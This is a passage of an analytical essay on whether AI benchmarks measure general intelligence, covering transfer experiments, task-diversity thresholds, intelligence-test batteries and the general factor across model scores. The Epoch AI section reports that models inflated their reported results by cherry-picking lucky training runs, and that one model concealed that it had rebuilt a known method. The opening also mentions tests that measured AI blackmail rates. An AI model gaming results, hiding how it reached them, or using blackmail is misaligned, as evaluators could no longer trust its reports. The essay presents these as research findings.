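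It is less clear why the advice carried over. Before training, another copy of Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. So changing the situation was not enough, and the quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. In a related experiment, training on other material unlike the test, documents about those principles together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding more varied exercises gave a smaller improvement. Experiments that directly vary the number of kinds of training task are needed to find out how many a system needs before its skill transfers.

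All these results come from Anthropic testing its own models, and the audit was an older version that covered a limited set of faults. But Anthropic had little to gain from reporting that a method it had used on two released models worked less well than the test suggested.

### A method the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tried to set a task whose solution the tested models could not have seen. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. It compared their results with SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in either model's training data. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat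 and no internet access.

Neither Sol nor Fable 5 invented a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved only 15%, and Sol seems to have done this by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method made no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping whichever scored best by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The method resembles the leaderboard attack.

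While Epoch was preparing the report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned the technique in its write-up, but it had searched the provided code for the name. Owen and Bye believe that memory accounts for most of its score. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild SDPO, but gave up after several failed experiments and submitted something else.

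Astra may have scored higher than Sol because it knew the answer, but it is also a more capable model and might have done better even on a method that neither had seen. A single task can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of ability.

Epoch came closer to a controlled comparison when it gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, which changed the model's knowledge but not its ability. Fable 5 still failed to match the published result. Implementing the idea was evidently difficult too, so the low scores on the original task don't measure inventiveness alone. They also don't show how the models compare with people, because SDPO's inventors chose their own problem, and most researchers would probably fail to rediscover a particular technique on demand. To make that comparison, Epoch would have to give the same task and computing budget to human researchers who hadn't read the paper.

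## Experiments on how many training tasks produce transfer

Defenders of broad benchmark suites argue that as the number of tasks grows, storing a separate solution for each comes to take more space than storing what they have in common. The Occam bound uses this difference to assess a finished program, but it can't be used to predict which kind of program training will produce. If the argument also holds for training, a network trained on more tasks, and more varied ones, should do better on tasks it has never practised.

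Researchers test how the number of training tasks affects transfer by training copies of one network on different numbers of tasks and comparing the copies on new tasks. They give every copy about the same total practice, since otherwise an improvement might come from extra practice rather than extra tasks.

### New levels of the same game

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. OpenAI researchers designed it so that a program could generate as many different levels as they wanted. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a network on between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one copy on a new level every time. The table gives the percentage of levels that some of the copies completed, averaged over five runs:

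| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| About 2 million, each new | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The copy that scored highest on its own training levels scored lowest on new ones.

The number of levels needed varied widely with the network and the game. After training on 16,000 CoinRun levels, a smaller network completed only 87.6% of new ones. In a maze game, the larger network needed about 64,000 training mazes before it did almost as well on new mazes as on familiar ones.

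*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment on Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, with between 100 and 100,000 training levels per game. Networks trained on few levels memorized them in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. The paper also reports training networks on levels that always came in the same order, much as they do in Atari games. These networks became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

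These results fit the hypothesis well, but each network played only one game. A new CoinRun level requires the same running and jumping as the old ones, so succeeding on it is local generalization in Chollet's sense.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks simple enough to calculate what a perfect memorizer would do. Game levels are too complicated for this calculation. Each task was a hidden rule for turning inputs into an output. The prompt contained up to 16 examples of the rule, and the network had to predict each output from the examples before it. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it could learn a new rule only from the prompt.

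Each rule in the experiment multiplied eight inputs by their own hidden numbers and added up the results, plus some random noise. For a simpler example, suppose each rule has only one hidden number, w. The training set contains only two tasks, w = 1 and w = 4, and the new task is w = 2. In the prompt, an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4. The network has to predict the output for 3, which is 6.

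1. A network that has memorized its training tasks compares the examples with each stored rule. The rule w = 1 predicts 1 and 2, so its squared errors add up to 1 + 4 = 5. The rule w = 4 predicts 4 and 8, and its squared errors add up to 4 + 16 = 20.
2. The best possible memorizer weights each stored rule by exp(−error / 2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the noise. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiment, the weights are e⁻¹⁰ and e⁻⁴⁰. Practically all the weight falls on w = 1, and the network answers 3.
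3. A network with a general method estimates w from the examples alone. The method that Raventós and colleagues used for comparison, ridge regression, gives w = (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 10/5.25, or about 1.9. The network answers 5.7.

With more examples of the new task, the memorizer would assign even higher probability to its wrong rule, while the general method's estimate would approach 2. But on the training task w = 4, the memorizer outputs the correct answer, 12, and the general method outputs 11.4. Training rewards accuracy only on the training tasks, so we might expect the network to memorize them however many there are.

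The network matched a perfect memorizer when trained on up to about 64 tasks. With more training tasks, it did increasingly well on new tasks and slightly worse than the memorizer on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More practice on each task made the network behave more like the memorizer below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

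That is far too few tasks for a memorizer to have a close match for every new rule. A grid with only ten values for each of the eight hidden numbers would contain 100 million rules. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, although the number of possible rules grew exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorize.

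Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had already found a similar change with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022). They turned handwritten digits into thousands of tasks by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them. With more, it learned to use the examples in the prompt to identify which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192, it could learn a task with a new scramble from the examples in the prompt.

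This ability partly carried over to other pictures. After 99 examples, a network trained only on scrambled digits identified 62% of items of clothing correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It got only 19% on small colour photographs and 15% on photographed house numbers. But ordinary training on the same 99 examples gave 15% and 10%, so the low scores may be due more to the small number of examples than to a limit to transfer.

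### Why networks switch, and whether the switch lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the threshold as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In simplified form, their model is

log odds of memorizing = c × N^(1−α) × accuracy gain − extra complexity

N is the amount of training. The accuracy gain is how much better memorizing predicts the training tasks than the general method does, and the extra complexity reflects how many more bits it takes to describe the memorized solution. The constants c and α come from fitting the model to data. The network memorizes when the total is positive and uses the general method when it is negative.

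As a hypothetical example, suppose the first term is 0.5 × √N and the extra complexity is 50. At N = 2,500, the total is 25 − 50 = −25, so the network uses the general method. It switches to memorizing once N passes 10,000. Now suppose doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra complexity to 100 and halves the accuracy gain, making the first term 0.25 × √N. The network then switches at N = 160,000, after 16 times as much training.

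Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the behaviour of transformers almost perfectly on three kinds of task, including regression, using three fitted constants. They also confirmed that a network can generalize at first and later memorize, and that wider networks memorize more. They dispute one of Raventós and colleagues' findings, because in their own experiments networks with many training tasks still shifted slowly towards memorizing. If that is right, the apparent threshold in the number of tasks depends partly on when training stops.

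Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, suggest two thresholds in the number of training tasks. Their tasks were random sequences of ten symbols, and each task had its own table of how likely one symbol was to follow another. With fewer than about 94 tasks, the network memorized the tables. With between 94 and about 7,000, it learned a general method first but memorized the tables if training went on long enough. Above 7,000, it seems to keep using the general method, because it can't reliably store that many tables. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how quickly the time to memorize grew, since no one can rule out a switch to memorizing after still more training.

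The lower threshold depended on which ability developed faster. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general method, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorizing by telling the network which task it was doing.

The hypothesis about storage is broadly right, but no particular number of tasks guarantees transfer, because the number needed varies with network size, training length and the kind of task. Since larger networks have more room to memorize, we can't assume that a frontier model would begin to transfer at the same number of tasks as these small networks.

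### Variety among the tasks

Training on a thousand nearly identical tasks produces less transfer than training on a thousand different ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each regression rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained networks on rules within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on rules in all directions. Networks trained within a narrow angle did well on new rules within that angle but badly on rules outside it. Once the angle reached about 120°, they did about equally well in every direction.

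In ten dimensions, about 94% of the possible rules lie within 120°, even though 120° is only two-thirds of the maximum angle. The networks therefore reached full generality only when little remained outside their training region. Some transfer appeared much earlier. Networks trained within 45°, which covers less than 1% of the possible rules, did somewhat better on distant rules than a perfect memorizer of that region could.

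Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that a simplified transformer can transfer to every combination of its training rules, including combinations that never occurred in training, but not to other rules. For example, if some training tasks depend only on the first of three inputs and others only on the second, the network can learn a new task that depends on both, but not one that depends on the third. Its error grows with the angle between the new rule and the training rules.

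The proof covers only linear rules, but experiments with more complicated rules point the same way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, found that when a transformer was given examples of an unfamiliar kind of function, it seemed to fit them with a kind it had already learned. A network that has learned only to fit straight lines, for example, will fit the best straight line to points on a curve.

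### Instruction tuning with held-out tasks

Language models allow a more realistic test, because researchers can leave out a whole type of task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. They grouped the datasets into 12 types and trained a language model further on them, a method called instruction tuning. To test the model on one type, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they left every dataset of that type out of this training.

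The tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters and beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues held out three types of task and tuned the model on one to seven others. The average score on the held-out types rose with nearly every addition and showed no sign of levelling off.

This is better evidence of transfer than CoinRun, since translation and logical inference differ much more than two levels of a game. But before tuning, FLAN had already trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of text, which probably included many examples of reasoning similar to the held-out types. Tuning may mainly have taught it to do on request what it could already do. Two results support this reading. Models tuned on the same data without instructions did much worse on the held-out types. FLAN also beat the untuned model on only three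 of seven tasks that mostly involved finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds little.

In the regression experiments, a smaller network needed fewer tasks to become general, but instruction tuning made language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. Because model size had different effects in the two settings, a threshold found on toy problems may not apply to language.

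Later researchers built larger collections for the same kind of test. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 1,600 tasks. Its English portion has 757 tasks of 60 types for training and 119 tasks of 12 other types for testing, according to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023).

### Reinforcement learning in many environments

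Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The problems and rewards come from an environment, such as an imitation online shop or a program that generates puzzles and checks the answers.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 puzzle environments by hand, for tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. They set 50 aside and trained four small language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. All four models did better on the 50 held-out environments as the number of training environments grew. The improvement can't come from more data, because a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

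Zeng and colleagues also took a model that had stopped improving on its original training data and trained it on all 400 environments. This raised its average score on six published reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing the original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. But the six benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and logic, which are closely related to the puzzles. The researchers also chose the 50 held-out environments at random from their own collection, so these came from the same population as the training environments.

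Transfer between less similar environments is much weaker. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in five. The table gives the change in score, in points, for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, an online shop | +72.6 | +6.3 |
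| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | +18.1 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft, a crafting game | +59.4 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld, household chores described in text | +78.6 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | +24.7 | +1.4 |

On average, the model improved by about 51 points in the environments where it had trained and by about 3 in others. A model with 7 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, and training in the grid world cut its score in the online shop from 28.6 to 10.3. Transfer within a single environment, however, was strong. The larger model gained 60 points on difficult shopping tasks after practising only easy ones.

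Xi and colleagues got consistently strong results overall by mixing five environments during training. With so few environments, they could not test whether transfer improves sharply once there are hundreds.

How well a skill transfers may also depend on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) finds strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, and attributes it to the large amount of material on these subjects in the original training text. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the reinforcement learning environments.

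### What the spending on environments buys

AI companies spend heavily on training environments, many of which imitate websites and office software. Sceptics take this as a sign that models still acquire skills one at a time and that the companies are, in Chollet's terms, buying skill. They argue that if a model could learn an unfamiliar spreadsheet program as a new employee does, its developers would not need to build a copy for it to practise on.

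The opposing view is that each environment matters more for the variety it adds than for the skill it teaches. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents become general by training under different rules, actions and consequences. If so, adding more tasks to the same environment is not enough. Defenders of the spending can compare it with training on web text, which taught models many skills that nobody had prepared them for individually.

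The two views predict different results in an environment that is new to the model. If companies are buying separate skills, the hundredth training environment should help there about as little as the first. If they are buying breadth, models should score higher at first and learn faster as the number of training environments grows. The puzzle experiment favours the second view for puzzles, but training on one of the shop, the chores and the games brought only small gains on the others, as sceptics would expect.

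Both experiments were far smaller than the work done at frontier laboratories. A larger attempt, *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026), trained one model on a very diverse set of environments but tested it mainly on those same environments, so it leaves open whether the model learned transferable strategies or habits specific to each environment.

The spending is weak evidence for either view, because a company can profit from a model that handles one popular accounting program even if the skill transfers to nothing else.

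### Applying the threshold to a benchmark suite

The experiments found these thresholds by varying the number of tasks a network trained on, but the size of a benchmark suite is only the number of tasks a system was tested on. The thresholds therefore don't show that a suite with enough tasks must force a system to generalize. A model that masters a 57-task suite may have trained on millions of different problems, or its developers may have prepared it for those 57.

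We also cannot count a model's training tasks and compare the total with 8,192 or 32,768. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks. Even with a count, we would need to know the threshold for a model of that size, trained for that long, on tasks as varied as its own.

A system past the threshold has a general method only for the kind of task it trained on. The regression networks could learn new linear rules, and the CoinRun networks could complete new levels of CoinRun. A dispatcher could combine 57 such networks, one for each family in a suite, but it would have no method for a 58th family. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing transfer to a new family, but they tuned their model on at most eleven types of task, and it had already been trained on much of the web.

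## Broad test batteries and the correlations between scores

Testers often can't find out what a system trained on, so they have to judge its breadth from its scores. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, so they use a battery, a set of short tests of different abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and copying patterns with blocks. In the 1973 paper that recommended studying chess, Newell also suggested building one program to take a standard battery, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). He wanted the program to take in the instructions for each test as well as do the test, which would exclude a plain dispatcher, because its builders have read the instructions for it.

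### Programs that take intelligence tests

Evans had already written a program, ANALOGY, for one kind of test. Each puzzle had drawings A, B and C and five possible answers, and the program had to complete "A is to B as C is to ...". For example, if A is a circle with a dot inside, B is an empty circle and C is a square with a dot inside, the answer is an empty square.

1. The program breaks every drawing into shapes and records the relations between them, such as "dot inside circle".
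2. It looks for a rule that turns A into B. Here the rule is to remove the dot from the circle.
3. For each possible answer, it loosens the rule until the rule also turns C into that answer. For an empty square, it only has to let the outer shape vary.
4. It picks the answer that needed the least loosening.

In 1987 Fischler and Firschein objected that engineers would have to prepare a machine specially for each kind of IQ test question, and that nobody could explain a new kind of question to the machine in ordinary conversation. Both objections apply to ANALOGY.

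Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to revive the approach with a much broader set of tests. They first called an agent intelligent if and only if it excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence. They then added tests of every mental ability, including creativity and mechanical skill, and defined AI as the attempt to build systems that do at least solidly on all of them. In *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), Bringsjord argues that a broad battery answers Fischler and Firschein. One part of the WAIS consists of spoken general questions, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic, and preparing a machine for every such question would be hard.

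The word "established" makes this a fixed suite, though a very large one. The work on Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, shows how builders can approach such a suite. PERI could solve any block-design puzzle in seconds because the researchers had worked out a general algorithm for that type. They then turned to the next part of the WAIS, arranging pictures into a story. The publisher keeps the real WAIS items confidential, but the researchers could still prepare because they knew what kind of puzzle to expect.

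Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, used a much cruder method to show how little such a score can mean. Their program had about 960 lines of code. It searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the type, then tried a few rules. Given 3, 6, 12, 24, for example, it found that each number is double the one before and answered 48. It also used a list of 25,143 words to find letters that complete one word and begin another. For types it couldn't handle, such as picture questions, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing.

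| Test | Program's IQ score |
|---|---|
| A.C.E. test | 108 |
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck (average) | 105.5 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The average over the twelve tests was 96, close to the human average of 100. But eight of the twelve came from Eysenck, and if his tests count only once, the average is 83. People also had to retype many questions in a form the program could read. For example, they changed the puzzle "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". An answer to this puzzle is "se", which gives "wise" and "sent".

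Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was a quarter of a semester's work for an undergraduate, and it could pass tests it had not seen beforehand. New items did not stop it because the tests reused a small number of formats. Sanghi and Dowe expected the program to fail on a test with unfamiliar formats, whereas a person would understand most of the questions.

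Programs like these were usually even narrower than the tests. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, surveyed about thirty, starting with ANALOGY, and found that very few could take more than one kind of test. They warned that a small dispatcher program, which they called a "big switch", could still pass a broad collection of tests by sending each problem to a specialized solver. They recommended using many different kinds of problem, produced by generators that keep making new ones. New problems would keep programs from relying on memorized answers, but to stop the switch, testers would also have to introduce kinds of problem that its builders hadn't prepared for.

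### Detterman's challenge

After IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have experts on human intelligence write a unique test battery for it. Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, set two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the second, they would have to supply all the algorithms before they knew the tests. He would call a machine "truly intelligent" only if it passed the second level.

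The second level is a test of developer-aware generalization, proposed eight years before Chollet gave it that name. It also meets an important condition of the mathematical guarantees, since the system is complete before anyone outside the testing team knows the tasks. The significance of a pass would depend on the tasks the experts write. If they wrote more number series and word puzzles, Sanghi and Dowe's program would start with an advantage.

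Dowe and Hernández-Orallo foresaw a different problem, which is that a battery selected because machines fail it would separate people from current machines but might not measure anything else. The experts could easily find tests that the average person passes and a given program fails, then replace those tests as programs improved. Websites do the same with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that keep bots out, and reading distorted letters is hardly a measure of intelligence.

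This objection applies to any test that discards the items current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did, but not to a battery that the experts write without first trying it on machines. Detterman's proposal is therefore sound if the experts choose tests for their variety and accept whatever result they get.

### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists also have a statistical argument for general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Language models show a similar pattern. If the pattern reflects one general ability, a broad battery could measure that ability without covering every task.

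A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figures in this table come from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), which compared 591 models. The arithmetic test is GSM8k, and the sentence test is WinoGrande, a large collection of puzzles modelled on Winograd schemas.

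| | Arithmetic | US history | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| US history | 0.67 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Sentences | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1 |

Suppose that one factor is all these tests have in common. Each test then has a *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. This is enough to work the loadings out:

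arithmetic loading² = (0.67 × 0.69) / 0.89 ≈ 0.52

The loading for arithmetic is therefore about 0.72. The same calculation gives about 0.93 for history and 0.96 for sentences. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. The three shares (0.52, 0.86 and 0.92) average 0.77, so one factor would account for 77% of the variation in the scores.

Three tests can't show whether one factor is enough, because three loadings can always reproduce three correlations like these. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check. Ilić and Gignac's elementary mathematics test had correlations of 0.50 with history and 0.47 with sentences. If one factor were enough, its loading would be about 0.51 and its correlation with arithmetic would be 0.51 × 0.72, or 0.37. The actual correlation was 0.62, so the two mathematical tests evidently share something that the others lack.

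Ilić and Gignac found the same in their full set of twelve tests. All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single factor fitted the data badly, but the fit was acceptable once they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed for extra similarity between three pairs of tests. In that model, the general factor explained 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% for people.

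Other researchers have found even stronger general factors. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. That component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

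Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, launched in 2025, puts this regularity to practical use. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, with roughly this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Since models don't all have to take the same tests, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if the old one's benchmarks are now saturated. But the formula assumes a single scale, so the index isn't further evidence for a general factor.

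### Whether the factor is general ability

Dispatchers, which send each task to a separate solver, could produce a perfect general factor. Suppose three companies each build ten solvers, one for each task in a suite, and each splits its budget equally among its solvers. The poorest company's system scores 40% on every task, the next 60% and the richest 80%. The correlation between any two tasks is then 1, and one factor explains all the variation in scores, although none of the systems could do an eleventh task. Conversely, if all the systems were good at everything, and equally so, their scores wouldn't vary and there would be no general factor.

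The factor describes differences between systems, so it can't by itself measure the breadth of any one system. Psychologists have also long disputed what the factor means in people, where it is called *g*. Krakauer separates *g* as a statistical summary of scores from *g* as an ability that causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the statistical pattern would also appear if each test drew on many small, separate processes and different tests shared some of them.

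Language models have several things in common that could take the place of the companies' money in the example:

- **Size.** In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between a model's general-factor score and its number of parameters was 0.54. Size therefore accounts for about 29% of the variation in that score (0.54² = 0.29).
- **Date.** Later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. This leaves a strong factor, but it doesn't remove the effect of computing power, because models released in the same month may differ greatly in how much they used.
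- **Data and targets.** Developers train on much the same text from the internet, and they compete on the same well-known benchmarks.
- **Format.** Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU. A model that had practised lettered multiple-choice questions would have done better on all nine, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments suggest.

None of these explanations excludes general ability. More computing power might improve each skill separately, as money does in the example, or it might improve something that many skills depend on. Correlations among familiar tests fit both possibilities. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to improve one skill and check whether others improved too, or try the models on a kind of task they hadn't practised. The transfer experiments did this. Instruction tuning helped large models with held-out types of task, but reinforcement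 learning in one environment helped little in others.

Krakauer thinks that the general factor is weakening as developers build models specialized in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation in scores in the year to March 2024, 80% in the following six months and 64% after that. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variation on average.

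He also reports that when he subtracted the general factor from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialization beneath the general factor. A simpler explanation is that the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. This alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The pattern among the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

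### From human populations to machines

Even a sound general factor would describe only the population whose scores it came from. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that nobody knows what the right population of machines is, since programmers can make a machine behave in any way a computer can, including failing easy items and passing hard ones. How closely a task is related to *g* in people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. A small program can complete number series, which is closely related to *g* in people, while reading distorted letters was hard for machines for years even though it probably has little to do with *g*.

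Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that a link found in people need not hold in machines. Researchers have partly answered this objection by measuring the correlations between language models' scores on different benchmarks. But those correlations don't show whether high scores go with success at ordinary work. Grok 4 scored well on exams but poorly on the Remote Labor Index, which suggests that this link can be weak.

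Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument also counts against dismissing machines too quickly. Engineers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. This finding weakens critics' claim that such errors prove classifiers understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, but that isn't usually taken to mean they lack general intelligence.

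That is a good reply to someone who relies on a single strange error, but it is weaker when the errors have a common cause. A person who misjudges the length of a line in an illusion can still measure it with a ruler. If a system fails in a whole class of ordinary situations and can't recover with practice or tools, the failures are evidence that it lacks an ability, however strange or familiar they look.

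### A definition with ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to define general intelligence by a human test battery. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of research on correlations between tests. It covers ten broad domains, each weighted 10%.

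| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

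Hendrycks and colleagues call this uneven profile "jagged". They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't store new memories may reread a long record of earlier work every time. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on jobs that require weeks of accumulated knowledge. But people use notebooks too, so whether a workaround should count against a system depends on how well it works.

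The battery's main safeguard against gaming is that it defines tasks rather than datasets. A grader who wants to assess reading comprehension can use the best tests available at the time, and solving the published examples doesn't count as solving the task. Graders are advised to reword questions or substitute similar ones to catch models that have trained on the tests. These precautions work well against leaked answers, but developers can still train on the tasks because the full list is public.

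Two of the domains are harder to prepare for than the rest. On-the-spot reasoning requires solving new problems without relying on learned habits, and memory storage requires retaining new material over time. A dispatcher with ten ordinary solvers would do badly at both. But testers must use particular kinds of problem, such as working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback or solving the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark, and developers can prepare for those. The definition is therefore harder to satisfy through shortcuts than a suite of school subjects, and it would be harder still if graders had to invent new kinds of problem.

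Another criticism concerns the total score. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the established theory of human abilities can't settle how to adapt the tests to machines, weight the domains or combine the scores. Adding up the ten scores gives GPT-5 57%, but multiplying them and taking the tenth root, another standard kind of average, gives it 0%, because it scored zero for memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The profile is more useful than the total because it shows what GPT-5 couldn't do.

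### Chen and colleagues' cascade of evidence

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that general intelligence has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, don't propose a definitive test. They recommend judging machines as we judge people, by evidence that becomes more and more demanding. In a university article about their work, Erika Johnson lists three tiers:

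1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test.
2. Gold-medal results at olympiads, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve.

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues considered the first two tiers met. They don't require the third, because hardly anyone reaches it. They also reject demands that no person could satisfy, such as never making a mistake or mastering every subject. They answer the objection that language models have no body with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and whose intelligence was not in doubt.

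They are most critical of sceptics who respond to each success by predicting failure at the next step, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This criticism doesn't apply to a sceptic who named a further test in advance and accepts the result.

The cascade's weak point is its comparison of models with people. As with chess, an olympiad medal is stronger evidence of general intelligence in a teenager than in a model, because only the model can practise on millions of similar problems. The results from different tiers also aren't independent, since developers prepare their models for both conversation and competitions.

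The best argument Chen and colleagues can make is that preparation of this kind doesn't explain why the same model can also give legal advice, plan a holiday and find the fault in somebody's code. Nobody built separate solvers for all the things people ask language models to do, so a dispatcher would have failed on most of them. This is strong evidence of general intelligence in the sense of wide competence. It is weaker evidence of an ability to handle unprepared tasks, because the training text contains examples of legal advice, holiday plans and repaired code.

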